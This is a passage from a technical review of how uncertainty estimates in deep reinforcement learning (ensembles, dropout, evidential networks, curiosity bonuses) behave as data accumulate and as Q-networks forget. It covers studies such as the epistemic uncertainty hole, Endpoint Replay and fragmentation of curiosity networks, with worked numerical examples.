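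Extra gradient steps can still usefully reduce disagreement within an ensemble, because a network that has trained only briefly hasn't yet learned all it can from its data, and its predictions still depend heavily on its random starting weights. But extra steps can't replace missing data. If ten networks fit the same five examples ever more closely, they may come to agree on those examples, and possibly elsewhere, without any new evidence.

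New data can also reduce uncertainty less than expected when they repeat information from earlier data. The formula 1/(1 + *n*) assumes that the returns have independent noise. If they all shared the same noise, for instance because of one lucky event early in the episode, the variance would stay at 1/2 no matter how many there were. Consecutive frames of a game are often nearly this redundant.

Data reduce epistemic uncertainty about a state only to the extent that they are relevant to it. A million transitions with the pole upright provide little information about what to do when it leans 10 degrees. An exact learner would become very certain about upright states but stay about as uncertain as before about leaning ones.

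### Keeping what earlier data taught

An exact Bayesian learner never has to look at old data again, because its posterior after each batch of data becomes its prior for the next. In the example with returns, it only needs to store the current estimate and the number of returns. One might hope that a network's weights do something similar, especially with a large replay buffer as a backup.

Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, distinguish what an agent has experienced from what it has retained. They measure the remaining epistemic uncertainty by the number of bits the agent would still have to learn about its environment if it had absorbed everything relevant in its history. A real agent has only its retained knowledge, which for DQN means the weights and the replay buffer. That knowledge comes from the history, so it can't contain more information about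 the environment than the history does:

$$H(\text{environment} \mid \text{retained knowledge}) \geq H(\text{environment} \mid \text{full history})$$

Here *H* is the entropy, the average number of bits still missing. As the history gets longer, the left-hand side can rise on average because the agent may discard more information than it learns, whereas the right-hand side cannot.

Suppose a learner stores only the ten most recent returns and computes an exact posterior from them. Its variance for a state cannot fall below 1/11. If the next ten returns all come from an unrelated state, its variance for the first state rises back to 1, the value it had before any data. The learner has twice as much experience as before, but it is right to be uncertain because it no longer stores any returns from the first state.

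Lu and colleagues consider some of these losses acceptable, because an agent with limited memory in a complex environment can't keep everything and its designer has to decide what matters most. DQN, for example, prioritises Q-values over other facts about the game. This is a fair defence of forgetting what the screen looked like, but a Q-network can also forget the Q-values, which is a more serious failure of this premise.

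### What exact updating guarantees

The theorem about expected variance holds even when the observation is noisy or the agent chose it because it looked promising. An observation that is independent of θ leaves the variance unchanged.

The "well specified" condition is hard to meet in Q-learning. Because of bootstrapping, the targets are not independent measurements of a fixed quantity, so ten updates towards an inaccurate target should not count as ten pieces of evidence. The correct value of an action also changes when the policy changes, unless the agent is estimating the values of the optimal policy.

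A model that ignores such changes can report very low uncertainty about an estimate that is no longer correct. In the example with returns, the variance is 0.01 after 99 returns, even if the policy has changed and the old average is now far off. Now suppose the model correctly includes drift in the true average, which changes between returns by a random amount with variance 0.1. With exact updating, the posterior variance falls to about 0.27 and stays there, however many more returns arrive. If the returns stop, the variance grows by 0.1 at every step.

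A misspecified model can therefore show a reassuring fall in uncertainty when a better model would correctly show it levelling off or rising. The theorem still holds for the drifting average because it compares uncertainty about one fixed quantity before and after an observation, not uncertainty about last week's Q-value with uncertainty about today's.

### More training images, less uncertainty

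Testing whether the estimates track the true posterior is easier in supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, than in reinforcement learning. Researchers can add data to a fixed task and see whether the estimates fall. There is no changing policy, and each network can train on the whole dataset at once, so forgetting is much less of a worry.

The best-known supporting result is from Kendall and Gal. They trained networks on a quarter, half and all of two image datasets, Make3D and CamVid, and averaged the uncertainty over test images. The networks estimated the distance to each point in a photograph for Make3D and labeled each part of a street scene for CamVid.

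| Share of training data | Make3D epistemic | Make3D aleatoric | CamVid epistemic (× 1,000) | CamVid aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 7.73 | 0.506 | 1.96 | 0.106 |
| 1/2 | 4.38 | 0.521 | 1.66 | 0.156 |
| All | 2.78 | 0.485 | 1.36 | 0.111 |

As the theory predicts, epistemic uncertainty fell at every step, while aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend. But epistemic uncertainty fell more slowly than 1/*n*. On Make3D, a 1/*n* rate would have reduced it from 7.73 to about 1.9 with four times the data, but it fell only to 2.78. On CamVid, it fell by less than a third.

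They also tested the networks on photographs of indoor scenes from another dataset. With four times the training data, uncertainty about the indoor scenes fell from 15.0 to 4.87 for the networks trained on Make3D, but rose slightly, from 10.9 to 11.8, for those trained on CamVid. There is only one number per setting, so the small rise could be chance. Still, quadrupling the number of street scenes in CamVid did not reduce uncertainty about indoor scenes, which illustrates why the data have to be relevant.

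### The hole

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard design for image recognition, on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Uncertainty on new CIFAR-10 images rose as the training set grew to about a thousand images, then fell as it grew further. The initial rise was the wrong direction, since more data should reduce epistemic uncertainty on the task the networks are learning.

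When the dataset was very small, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were too low and also no use for spotting mistakes, because they were about the same for the images it misclassified as for the others. The ensemble was clearly more uncertain about the images it misclassified when it had plenty of data.

Fellaji and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. Ensemble uncertainty is high only if the networks disagree, and networks that have learned almost nothing may all make similar predictions. If ten networks each give every class a 10% chance, their disagreement is zero, even though none of them can distinguish the classes. After training on a few hundred images, they make definite predictions and start to disagree. Disagreement could also start low and then rise in an ensemble of new Q-networks that all predict values near zero.

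They then measured how common such failures are by training small networks of five sizes on growing fractions of the MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 datasets. Each larger training set included all the images from the smaller one. The table shows how often moving to the next larger training set lowered the average uncertainty.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
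| Dropout sampling | 100% | 92% | 77% |
| Dropout with label smoothing | 78% | 55% | 38% |
| Evidential networks | 92% | 88% | 92% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 100% | 88% | 42% |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | 100% | 97% | 98% |

On CIFAR-10, adding data did not lower the ordinary ensemble's uncertainty more than half the time. *Label smoothing*, which trains networks to give less extreme probabilities, made this problem worse, as one would expect if the cause is that the networks start out too similar.

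Fellaji and colleagues argue that the estimates must be poor approximations of the posterior, since exact mutual information cannot rise on average. They are probably right, but their test doesn't quite match the theorem, because they averaged over test images, while the theorem averages over possible new training data. A single unlucky batch of training images could raise even the exact value for many test images at once. Ruling this out would require several independently drawn series of training sets, although bad luck is unlikely to explain failures this frequent.

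Their remedy, the *conflictual loss* in the last row, gives each of the ten networks a slight bias towards a different class, equivalent to adding one fake example of that class for every 20 real ones. The networks therefore disagree when there are no data, and real data gradually overcome the biases.

The conflictual loss makes the estimates fall with more data almost every time, but that doesn't show that they are the right size. On CIFAR-10, the average uncertainty was 0.507 with the conflictual loss and 0.102 with an ordinary ensemble, and nobody knows the exact value. The conflictual loss's estimates worked better than the ordinary ensemble's for detecting images from a different dataset when the networks had trained on CIFAR-10, but slightly worse when they had trained on MNIST. They also worked slightly worse for detecting misclassified images on all three datasets.

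### Larger networks, smaller estimates

Estimates can also shrink when the amount of data stays the same. Fellaji and Pennerath found that uncertainty usually fell as they made the networks larger, although in theory it should rise, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same images. In the follow-up study, ordinary ensembles behaved as the theory predicts in none of the size comparisons on MNIST and in fewer than one in five on the other two datasets.

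Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, demonstrated one way this can happen. He sorted 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups, averaged the predictions within each group, and measured the disagreement between the groups. The measured uncertainty collapsed as the groups got larger. The networks and their training data stayed the same, so the drop did not come from learning. It happened because the averages of large groups differ less from one another than individual networks do. For example, if single networks' predictions have a variance of 8, averages of four independently trained networks will have a variance of about 2.

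Kirsch suspects that a wide network behaves like a large group of smaller ones and averages away their differences internally. To test this, he extracted ten subnetworks from one wide network trained on MNIST. They disagreed with each other nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width did. He accepts that this result fits his explanation but doesn't prove it.

An agent's network normally stays the same size throughout training, so this collapse wouldn't by itself make uncertainty fall over time. But it means a low estimate may reflect the network's design rather than the amount of data behind it. The estimates can still rank inputs correctly even when their size is wrong. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks were slightly better at using uncertainty to recognize images of clothing as unfamiliar.

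### Six methods on a problem with known answers

Nobody knows the correct probabilities for real photographs, so Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated points on a plane, each belonging to one of two classes. They compared ordinary and conflictual ensembles, dropout sampling and evidential networks with two *nonparametric* Bayesian methods, which don't use neural networks and don't fix the number of parameters in advance. The training sets ranged from 250 to 10,000 points.

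Average uncertainty on new points from the same source fell or stayed level for five of the six methods but rose for evidential networks. This seems to conflict with the previous comparison, in which evidential networks followed the rule about 90% of the time. The two studies used different data and settings, and Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing from theirs. At the very least, one can't assume that a method that behaves well on one problem will behave well on another.

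The results far from the training data are more worrying. Nearly all the training points lay within about 30 units of the centre. At distances of 80 to 120 units, and again at 700 to 1,000, the ensembles and dropout sampling mostly gave an uncertainty close to zero and a probability close to 1 for one class. The two nonparametric methods generally gave high uncertainty there, as they should.

The likely reason is that these networks used the ReLU activation function, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Far from the data, such a network becomes a linear function of its inputs, so its class probabilities approach 0 or 1. If all the members of an ensemble move towards the same class, their predictions agree. A different activation function helped only sometimes. The uncertainty estimates for these distant points were already close to zero with 250 training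 points, so more data could hardly lower them. An ensemble's estimated uncertainty could be as low in a region with no training data as in one with plenty.

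## What happens to uncertainty estimates when a Q-network forgets

When a Q-network forgets, its uncertainty about the forgotten states should rise. Some uncertainty estimates do rise, but others stay low while the predictions become badly wrong, so an agent that relies on them gets no warning of the errors.

### The log and the network

Suppose an engineer logs every transition an agent collects. The engineer can then ask how uncertain an ideal learner would be after reading the whole log, or how uncertain a learner should be given only what the current network still encodes.

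The old transitions stay in the log after the network forgets, so a fresh network could still learn from them. But the agent chooses actions using its current network, which is part of what Lu and colleagues call the agent's retained knowledge. If that network has lost the values for a 10-degree lean, someone who can see only the network should be less sure what those values are.

Someone deciding whether to pay for more data should consider how much uncertainty the logged data leaves, because retraining on that data may be enough. Whether to trust the agent's next action depends instead on the uncertainty in the network. The estimate a program computes may track either uncertainty, or neither.

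### An estimate that rises

As an illustration, take the earlier exact learner, with prior and noise variances of 1, after 100 returns from one state. Its variance is 1/101, so its standard deviation is 0.10. The agent then stops visiting the state, and each later update reduces the weight of the old returns by 1%. After *m* updates the standard deviation is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.99^m}}$$

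| Updates since the last visit | Returns' remaining weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 36.6 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 4.9 | 0.41 |
| 500 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 1.00 |

Ideal inference from all the logged data would still give an uncertainty of 0.10 after 500 updates. The learner's uncertainty estimate is 0.78, and its value estimate has become less accurate because it has moved most of the way back to the prior mean. If the prior was right, the typical error has grown from 0.10 to about 0.60, so the learner's uncertainty estimate is a little too high but was right to increase.

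Schwartz (2025), in *Uncertainty Based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a DQN whose last layer is a Bayesian linear regression. The agent therefore has a posterior over that layer's weights and can compute a variance for every Q-value. At each update of the posterior, a *forgetting factor* α shrinks the accumulated evidence by a fraction α before the new batch comes in. With equal batches, the total evidence levels off at 1/α batches' worth, which is 100 batches when α is 0.01 and two when α is 0.5.

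One task was to name handwritten digits, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Uncertainty clearly declined only with the smallest factor, 0.01. With 0.5 and 0.9, uncertainty stayed higher and the agent performed worse. The ceiling on evidence explains this well enough, since an agent that never holds more than about two batches of evidence can't keep getting more certain.

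However, more forgetting helped in a harder task, Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves leads to a treasure. On a 20 × 20 grid, the agents with a factor of 0.9 were the most uncertain, explored the most and found the treasure most often. Agents with the best setting reached it only about 16 times in a million steps, but an epsilon-greedy DQN never did.

This kind of forgetting is deliberate and follows a formula, but it doesn't guarantee that uncertainty will rise for every state the agent no longer visits, because states share features. In the earlier linear example, the early state has features (1, 0) and the late state has features (0.8, 0.6). If the learner has plenty of data on the late state, the standard deviation for the early state after 500 updates is 0.54 instead of 0.78, because the late data also carry information about the first weight. With late features of (0.99,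 0.14), it would be 0.14.

That low figure is correct if the values are linear in those features. But a Q-network also learns the features, and training mostly on late states does little to keep early states distinct from them.

Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2023), in *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation*, built an estimate that sits closer to the log. They approximate the posterior over all of a Q-network's weights with a normal distribution, whose standard deviation for weight *i* is

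$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\omega\,(f_i + \epsilon)}}$$

Here *n* is the total number of steps the agent has collected, ω is a scale setting, $f_i$ is a running average of the squared gradient for that weight, and ε is a small constant. If the squared gradients stay the same, four times as many steps halve the uncertainty about every weight, including weights that matter mainly for states the agent hasn't seen since the first quarter of training. The running average can partly offset this because it shrinks for weights that recent data no longer affect, but *n* doesn't decrease when the network forgets.

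### An estimate that stays low

Suppose five networks predict 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 for an action whose correct Q-value is 10. The standard deviation of their predictions is 0.14. The networks then train on other states, and all five predictions rise by 4. Their average is now 14, so the error is 4, but the standard deviation is still 0.14. Someone who used the standard deviation to judge the likely error would think an error of 4, or 28 standard deviations, practically impossible.

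The arithmetic behind this is general. Averaged over the members of an ensemble, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Q_k - Q^*)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(Q_k - \bar{Q})^2}_{\text{spread}} + \underbrace{(\bar{Q} - Q^*)^2}_{\text{shared error}}$$

Here *Q\** is the correct value. The drift leaves the first part at 0.02 and raises the second from 0 to 16. Ensemble spread measures only the first part, so forgetting changes it only if the members forget in different ways.

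How differently they forget depends on how each one generalizes. In the linear example, fully fitting a late state moved the early prediction by the late error times the dot product of the two states' features. Suppose all five networks start out 5 too low on a late state:

| Dot products in the five networks | Average error on the early state | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All 0.8 | 4 | 0.14 |
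| 0.7, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 | 4 | about 0.4 |
| −0.8, −0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.8 | 0 | about 2.8 |

In the middle row the spread rises, but only to a tenth of the error. In the last row the networks' predictions differ widely, but their average stays correct. Real networks are probably closer to the first two rows, because similar inputs usually have similar gradients whatever the starting weights.

When every member of an ensemble trains on the same batches, they all see the same late states and correct the same errors, which pushes their estimates in the same direction. A common remedy is to give each network its own random subset of the data, but no subset can include early transitions that have left the buffer. Separate agents with separate buffers would differ more, though they may well stop visiting the same states as they all improve.

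Shared targets can erase disagreement between networks. Suppose three networks value the next state at 20, 22 and 27, and the reward is 1. If each network computes its own target with γ at 0.99, the targets are 20.8, 22.8 and 27.7, and about 98% of the variance passes back to the earlier state. If all three train towards the same target, based on their average of 23, they should all come to predict 23.8. The spread for the earlier state then goes to zero, even though the value of the next state is still unknown.

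*Bayesian Model-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Vaart, 2026) explains that Q-learning targets are themselves uncertain, and that a method has to pass this uncertainty on if its estimates are to reflect uncertainty about later steps. The dissertation also notes that ensemble members with identical designs tend to collapse to the same model. Two ways to keep them different are to train each one on a random subset of the data and to add a fixed random function to each network.

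The random functions might even make forgetting detectable. Each network has to learn to cancel its own random function on the states it visits. If it stops training on some of those states, the cancellation may decay, and the networks' predictions would then diverge because their random functions differ. The spread could plausibly rise as a result, but this isn't guaranteed, because the predictions could still all shift in the same direction by more than they diverge.

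### Uncertainty during DQN training

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) turned a common assumption into an explicit requirement that an agent should become more epistemically confident about states from an environment the longer it trains on states from that environment. They tested four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to DQN on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander (a spacecraft-landing task), with five random seeds each.

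| Method | Where the estimate comes from | Did uncertainty fall during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling | Variance of 80 predictions with random units switched off | No |
| Ensemble | Variance of 80 networks | No |
| Deep kernel learning | Distance from learned reference points | No |
| Evidential network | Estimated density of similar states | Yes |

For the three methods that failed the requirement, uncertainty rose or did not settle. Forgetting is one possible explanation, especially in CartPole. The replay buffer there held only 1,000 transitions and episodes ended after 200 steps, so five full-length episodes filled it. The ensemble also had trouble keeping its reward high in CartPole. If the networks were forgetting, a rising estimate would be correct even though it fails the requirement.

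But Charpentier and colleagues offer other explanations that are at least as good. Earlier work had proved that dropout estimates need not shrink as data accumulate, and nobody had shown that ensemble estimates do. Deep kernel learning doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so its estimate may include noise that training can't remove. Charpentier and colleagues attribute the ensemble's unstable reward to too little exploration, and the reward was more stable when the agent followed one randomly picked network. However, following one network also makes the data more varied, so it could reduce forgetting too. New networks can also start out in close agreement and then diverge as they learn, as Fellaji and Pennerath found with images.

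The evidential network's success is hard to interpret too. The network bases its evidence for a state on an estimated probability density, which must integrate to 1, so the density can't rise for some states without falling for others. If the density concentrates on the states the agent currently visits, uncertainty about those states falls even if the network has forgotten everything else.

The researchers logged uncertainty at each training step and name no fixed set of test states, so the curves seem to follow whatever states the agent was visiting at the time. The researchers also rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1, which makes trends easy to compare but hides how large the changes were.

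An average over visited states can move in the opposite direction from the uncertainty about any particular state. In this made-up example, the agent at first visits only group A:

| | Uncertainty about A | Uncertainty about B | Share of visits to B | Logged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0% | 0.4 |
| Later, without forgetting | 0.2 | 0.8 | 50% | 0.5 |
| Later, with forgetting | 0.9 | 0.2 | 100% | 0.2 |

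In the second row, the agent's uncertainty has fallen for both groups, but the logged average has risen because the agent now visits less familiar states. In the third row, the agent has forgotten group A, yet the average has fallen. Whether the average rises or falls is therefore only weak evidence of whether the agent has forgotten anything.

### A rise and then a fall

Uncertainty rose and then fell in another DQN study, *Some Supervision Required* by Tai, Terry and colleagues (2022). Their estimate doesn't use disagreement. It starts from δ, the square of the expected TD error at one step, and adds up the later ones with discounting:

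$$\mathcal{E}(s_t, a_t) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \geq t} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,|\delta_i|\right]}$$

An extra output of the Q-network learns to predict this quantity. The researchers trained DQN on CartPole, Acrobot, Mountain Car and LunarLander and combined 150 runs with varied settings. In CartPole, the estimate started small, rose, and then fell, while the test score mostly went up. Acrobot and Mountain Car showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In LunarLander, the hardest of the four, the estimate rose and then levelled off.

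Tai and colleagues think the estimate rises at first because the agent meets a growing variety of states and rewards, and falls once the predictions become accurate. A simpler reason for the low start is that a new network's predictions can be consistent with each other even when nearly all of them are wrong. In CartPole, a network that predicts zero everywhere has a TD error of only 1 at each step, though the correct Q-values can be close to 100. The TD loss in Sanati and colleagues' CartPole experiment also started low, rose and fell, so an estimate built from TD errors should do the same.

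For the same reason, the estimate can miss forgetting. If the predictions for a state and the next state both drift up by 4, the TD error changes by only 4 − 0.99 × 4 = 0.04. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't compute the expected TD error exactly, so they use single transitions, which inflates the estimate with aleatoric uncertainty.

In one CartPole run, the uncertainty estimate rose when performance collapsed, which is the kind of warning one would want from an agent that has forgotten something. But the curves show averages over whole episodes, so they cover only the states the agent was visiting at the time. An agent that starts dropping the pole also ends up in unusual positions, and the estimate might have risen for that reason alone. In Acrobot and Mountain Car, the estimate also jumped when the agent first reached an important goal, so a jump can accompany progress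 too.

### Deep Sea, where the policy never changes

Schmitt and colleagues tested their own uncertainty estimate on a 30 × 30 version of Deep Sea, in a setup that rules out a shift caused by the policy. In Deep Sea, a diver starts at the top left, moves down one row at a time, either left or right, and reaches the treasure only by going right every time. For 100 episodes, the agent moved entirely at random while the network learned. The researchers then grouped the states by number of visits and compared the uncertainty of the Q-values between groups.

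Uncertainty was clearly highest for states the agent had never visited and generally decreased as visits increased. So the estimate can track the amount of data when the policy stays the same.

However, this test compares different states at one moment rather than the same state over time. Under an unchanging random policy, states the agent visits often are also ones it has visited recently, so the test can't separate the effect of visit frequency on the estimate from that of recency. This distinction matters because forgetting can affect states the agent visited often but not recently. A harder test would let the agent visit one region hundreds of times, keep it away for the rest of training, and then check the estimates for the same states again.

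### Curiosity that comes back

Burda and colleagues' random network distillation trains one network to copy another and uses the copying error as an exploration bonus, which should shrink as a state becomes familiar. Lee and Kim (2019) pointed out in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* that the copying network trains mostly on recent states, so it can forget older ones, and the bonus for those states then rises again. They proposed training it on stored samples too, but they only argued that the bonus rises again and did not measure it.

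In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured the copying error on the opening screen of the Atari game Jamesbond throughout training. The error kept rising, even though every episode began with that same screen.

They reproduced the effect in a small grid to find the cause. Each of the 100 cells had its own random list of 32 numbers as its observation. An agent started in the centre and wandered at random, but could not return to the starting cell. The copying network trained on one observation at a time for a million steps.

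| Episodes | Copying error at the starting cell |
|---|---|
| Never reset | Rose |
| Always 200 steps | Kept falling |
| 10 steps longer each time | Rose |

When the episodes grew longer, the agent returned to the start about 450 times, and the last gaps between visits were over 4,000 steps. The starting cell's novelty went up because the network trained on more and more other cells between visits, even though each visit added data about the starting cell, which would normally be expected to lower its novelty. Agents in ordinary games often create the same conditions by surviving longer as they improve.

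Hwang and colleagues also measured the error at several points in one recorded Jamesbond episode where the player was about to die, using copying networks from three stages of training. The errors were lower after 60 million frames than after 20 million, but had risen again by 100 million. The screens were the same each time, so the rise can't come from measuring the error on different states. They suspect that the agent had begun to spend more time in the ocean, where the background and enemies are different.

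This is the most direct evidence that an estimate can rise again for familiar states during training. But the agents used PPO rather than DQN, and the network that forgot was the one that measures familiarity. That network and the one that picks actions can forget at different times, so the size of the bonus on the opening screen doesn't show whether the agent still knows what to do there.

### What forgetting does to exploration

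If an exploration bonus grows back, it can send an agent back to places it has already explored. Hwang and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the copying network with a count. They used MultiRoom-N6, where the agent has to open doors and walk through six rooms to reach a goal. The bonus for an observation was 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of visits. At each update they multiplied *N* by a number slightly below 1, so the bonus grew back between visits.

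With no decay, the agent reached a score of about 0.6 within 10 million steps. Multiplying the counts by 0.9995 at each update lowered the score, and multiplying them by 0.999 reduced it almost to zero. A factor of 0.999 halves a count about every 700 updates. An observation with a count of 1,000 would therefore look nearly new after 7,000 updates without a visit, and its bonus would rise from 0.03 to about 1.

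This is good evidence that a fading memory can ruin exploration, because nothing else about the bonus changed. But a network forgets some things faster than others, so the result doesn't show how much forgetting harms an agent with a learned bonus. In Schwartz's larger Deep Sea grid, faster discounting helped, probably because uncertainty that didn't fade kept the agent exploring.

The remedy that Hwang and colleagues propose is to use many small curiosity networks instead of one:

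1. If the copying error suddenly exceeds ten times its recent average, the program stores the current network, along with the observation that caused the jump, and starts a new one.
2. If a later observation closely matches a stored one, the program brings back the network that belongs to it.
3. The memory holds up to 800 networks. When it is full, a new one replaces the one that has gone unused longest.

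Each network then trains only on its own part of the game. In Jamesbond, the error on the opening screen rose briefly and then stayed about level. They compared scores on 16 Atari games after 100 million frames, with three runs per game. These are four of them:

| Game | PPO without a bonus | One curiosity network | Many curiosity networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamesbond | 3,061 | 2,946 | 13,073 |
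| River Raid | 9,861 | 11,659 | 15,924 |
| Freeway | 29.0 | 21.3 | 25.1 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 210 | 0 |

The method mostly helped in games whose screens vary a lot, as one would expect if it prevents forgetting. In Freeway, the program never started a second network, so the two versions were effectively the same, and the 18% difference between their scores gives an idea of the noise. The gain in Jamesbond is far too large for noise of that size to explain.

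The gain might not come only from better memory. Each new network starts untrained, so the agent gets new bonuses for exploring what lies ahead. Starting new networks at the same moments but never bringing back the old ones could separate the two effects. The method scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, and the researchers suspect that it split the game in the wrong places.

### The missing measurement

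None of these experiments tracked both ensemble spread and value error on fixed early states while a DQN's score declined. Separate experiments show that DQNs forget, that some uncertainty estimates rise during training, and that curiosity networks become less certain about a screen they have seen thousands of times. The claims that forgetting causes the rise in a DQN's estimates and that an ensemble can forget without any increase in spread are both inferences from these results.

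The experiment would not be very difficult. It could reuse the earlier test for forgetting, in which one copy trains with old data and another without, but replace the single networks with ensembles. Both ensembles would predict the values of a frozen policy, so that the correct answers for a few hundred saved early states stay the same. If error and spread both grow only in the ensemble without early data, forgetting has increased the error and the uncertainty estimate correctly reflects the increase. If the error grows there but the spread doesn't, the estimate fails to detect the forgetting. Running the experiment with shared and with separate targets would show how much sharing them affects the result.

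### When an agent relies on the estimate

Many exploration methods raise an action's predicted value when the prediction is uncertain. Suppose an action is worth 10 and the alternative is worth 8, but the five networks' average prediction for the better action has drifted to 6. If their standard deviation is 0.14, adding two standard deviations gives 6.28, which is still below 8. The agent takes the alternative every time and never collects the data that would correct the mistake. The standard deviation would have to exceed 1 for the agent to try the better action again.

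When forgetting makes a Q-value too high, the agent tends to try the action again and correct the value, provided it still reaches the state. But it may not retry an action whose value has become too low unless the uncertainty estimate prompts it to explore.

Systems that call a human when uncertainty is high have a similar problem. If the threshold were a standard deviation of 0.5, the learner with the fading data would trigger a call after about 350 updates without a visit, and the five drifting networks would never trigger one. A threshold based on recent values, like the one Abouelazm and colleagues use for their simulated car, could also miss a slow rise, because the threshold would rise too.

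An uncertainty estimate can be useful without being accurate. Tai and colleagues used theirs to decide when a learning agent should follow an existing policy, called the oracle. The agent imitates the oracle when the oracle's action might be much better than its own, given the uncertainty about both. In Ant, a task with a simulated four-legged robot, ordinary SAC learns early to stand still and takes a long time to get past that. With an oracle that could mostly walk, the agent learned to walk in about 15% of the steps.

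The researchers tried both the TD-based estimate and the variance of two Q-networks, and the choice between them mattered far less than the quality of the oracle. With an oracle that was stuck, the agent kept consulting it when uncertain and learned slightly more slowly than SAC. A forgetful agent whose uncertainty keeps returning could have the same problem, since it would keep consulting an oracle it had already surpassed.

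Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, tested whether ensembles help avoid catastrophes. In small grids with one square of lava, they trained nine DQNs separately and averaged their Q-values. The ensemble stepped into the lava less often than a single DQN on grids not used in training. In one example, a network acting alone would have walked into the lava, but the average of all nine avoided it.

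Averaging estimates reduces error when the networks make different mistakes. It would not help the five networks that all drifted to 14, because their average would also be 14.

They also trained five PPO agents on CoinRun, a game of running and jumping over lava towards a coin. A combined policy didn't reduce catastrophes much, but the spread of the five value estimates helped to predict them. For agents trained on only ten levels, a warning signal based on the average value and the spread predicted a fall into lava one step ahead better than one based on the average alone. The spread helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels.

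In CoinRun, a warning one step ahead often comes too late for a person to do much, because an agent that has jumped towards the lava can't change course in mid-air. The agents had also finished training before the test, which used 1,000 new levels, so the spread was detecting situations they had never learned to handle. It might not do as well with situations they had learned and then forgotten.

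## Methods that preserve earlier learning, and their effect on uncertainty

Methods for reducing forgetting keep more old data, limit how far new training changes old predictions, or direct training towards states the agent has become unsure of. Most studies of these methods report only the agent's scores. A good score doesn't guarantee good uncertainty estimates, so for most methods one has to infer the effect on uncertainty from how the method works.

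### Keeping more data

The simplest remedy is a larger replay buffer. In *Memory-efficient Reinforcement Learning with Value-based Knowledge Consolidation*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained DQN on Mountain Car and recorded which of the three actions it ranked highest in one randomly chosen state throughout training. With a buffer of 10,000 transitions, DQN mostly stuck to the best action once it had learned it, but with a buffer of 32 it repeatedly forgot and relearned it.

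A larger replay buffer doesn't always help. In a simplified version of the Atari game Seaquest, DQN scored about the same with a buffer of 10,000 transitions as with 100,000, and did much worse only with 1,000. Large buffers are also a problem for a robot that carries its own computer, since the usual buffer for a full Atari game takes up about 7 GB of memory. A larger buffer only delays the loss of the oldest data.

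Another option is to keep some early data permanently. Nousiainen, Engler and colleagues (2024) did this in *Laboratory Experiments of Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Optics Control*, for a controller that adjusts a flexible mirror to correct blurred starlight. They tested it on a laboratory bench at the European Southern Observatory. During 20 warm-up episodes at the start, which take less than 30 seconds in total, the program adds random noise to the mirror commands. It keeps this data in one dataset and the most recent data in another. The noisy data is probably worth keeping because it contains poor actions that a skilled controller no longer takes.

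Unlike a DQN, this controller learns to predict how the system will respond and uses those predictions to improve its policy. The study measured how well the mirror corrected the light, not uncertainty. It shows that a permanent store is practical, but the second dataset was only one part of the design, so the results aren't evidence that the store prevented forgetting. The danger buffer in the intrinsic fear method is a similar store for states just before a catastrophe.

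### Endpoint Replay

Panahi and colleagues found that a permanent store built from a random sample of all the agent's experience can train the network on wrong targets. Suppose the buffer keeps the transition from state A to state B but drops the one from B to C. The target for A depends on the predicted value of B, but no stored transition starts at B, so nothing corrects that prediction. It changes only as a side effect of training on other states, often towards the values of similar states. The network then learns a wrong value for A from the wrong value for B. Panahi and colleagues call targets like the one for A *unanchored*.

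Their method, Endpoint Replay, stores ten-step jumps instead of isolated transitions. Each jump consists of a state and action, the discounted rewards of the next ten steps, and the state and action at the end. The target is

$$r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{9} r_{t+10} + \gamma^{10} Q(s_{t+10}, a_{t+10})$$

Each jump starts where the previous one ended, so the network also trains on the states that supply the targets. A small ordinary buffer holds the newest transitions, which the program compresses into jumps as they leave the buffer. In the main Atari setting, 10,000 transitions and 90,000 jumps cover about the last 910,000 steps. Each batch of 32 contains 28 recent transitions and four jumps.

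The rewards in long jumps come from older policies that usually played worse, so the targets tend to be too low. To compensate, the loss penalizes predictions that are too low more heavily than predictions that are too high. But this also makes the agent overvalue actions with random outcomes. Suppose an action gives a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the loss gives four times as much weight to predictions that are too low, the network learns a value of 8 instead of 5, and the agent would prefer this gamble to a certain reward of 7. Panahi and colleagues say the current version isn't suitable for highly random environments.

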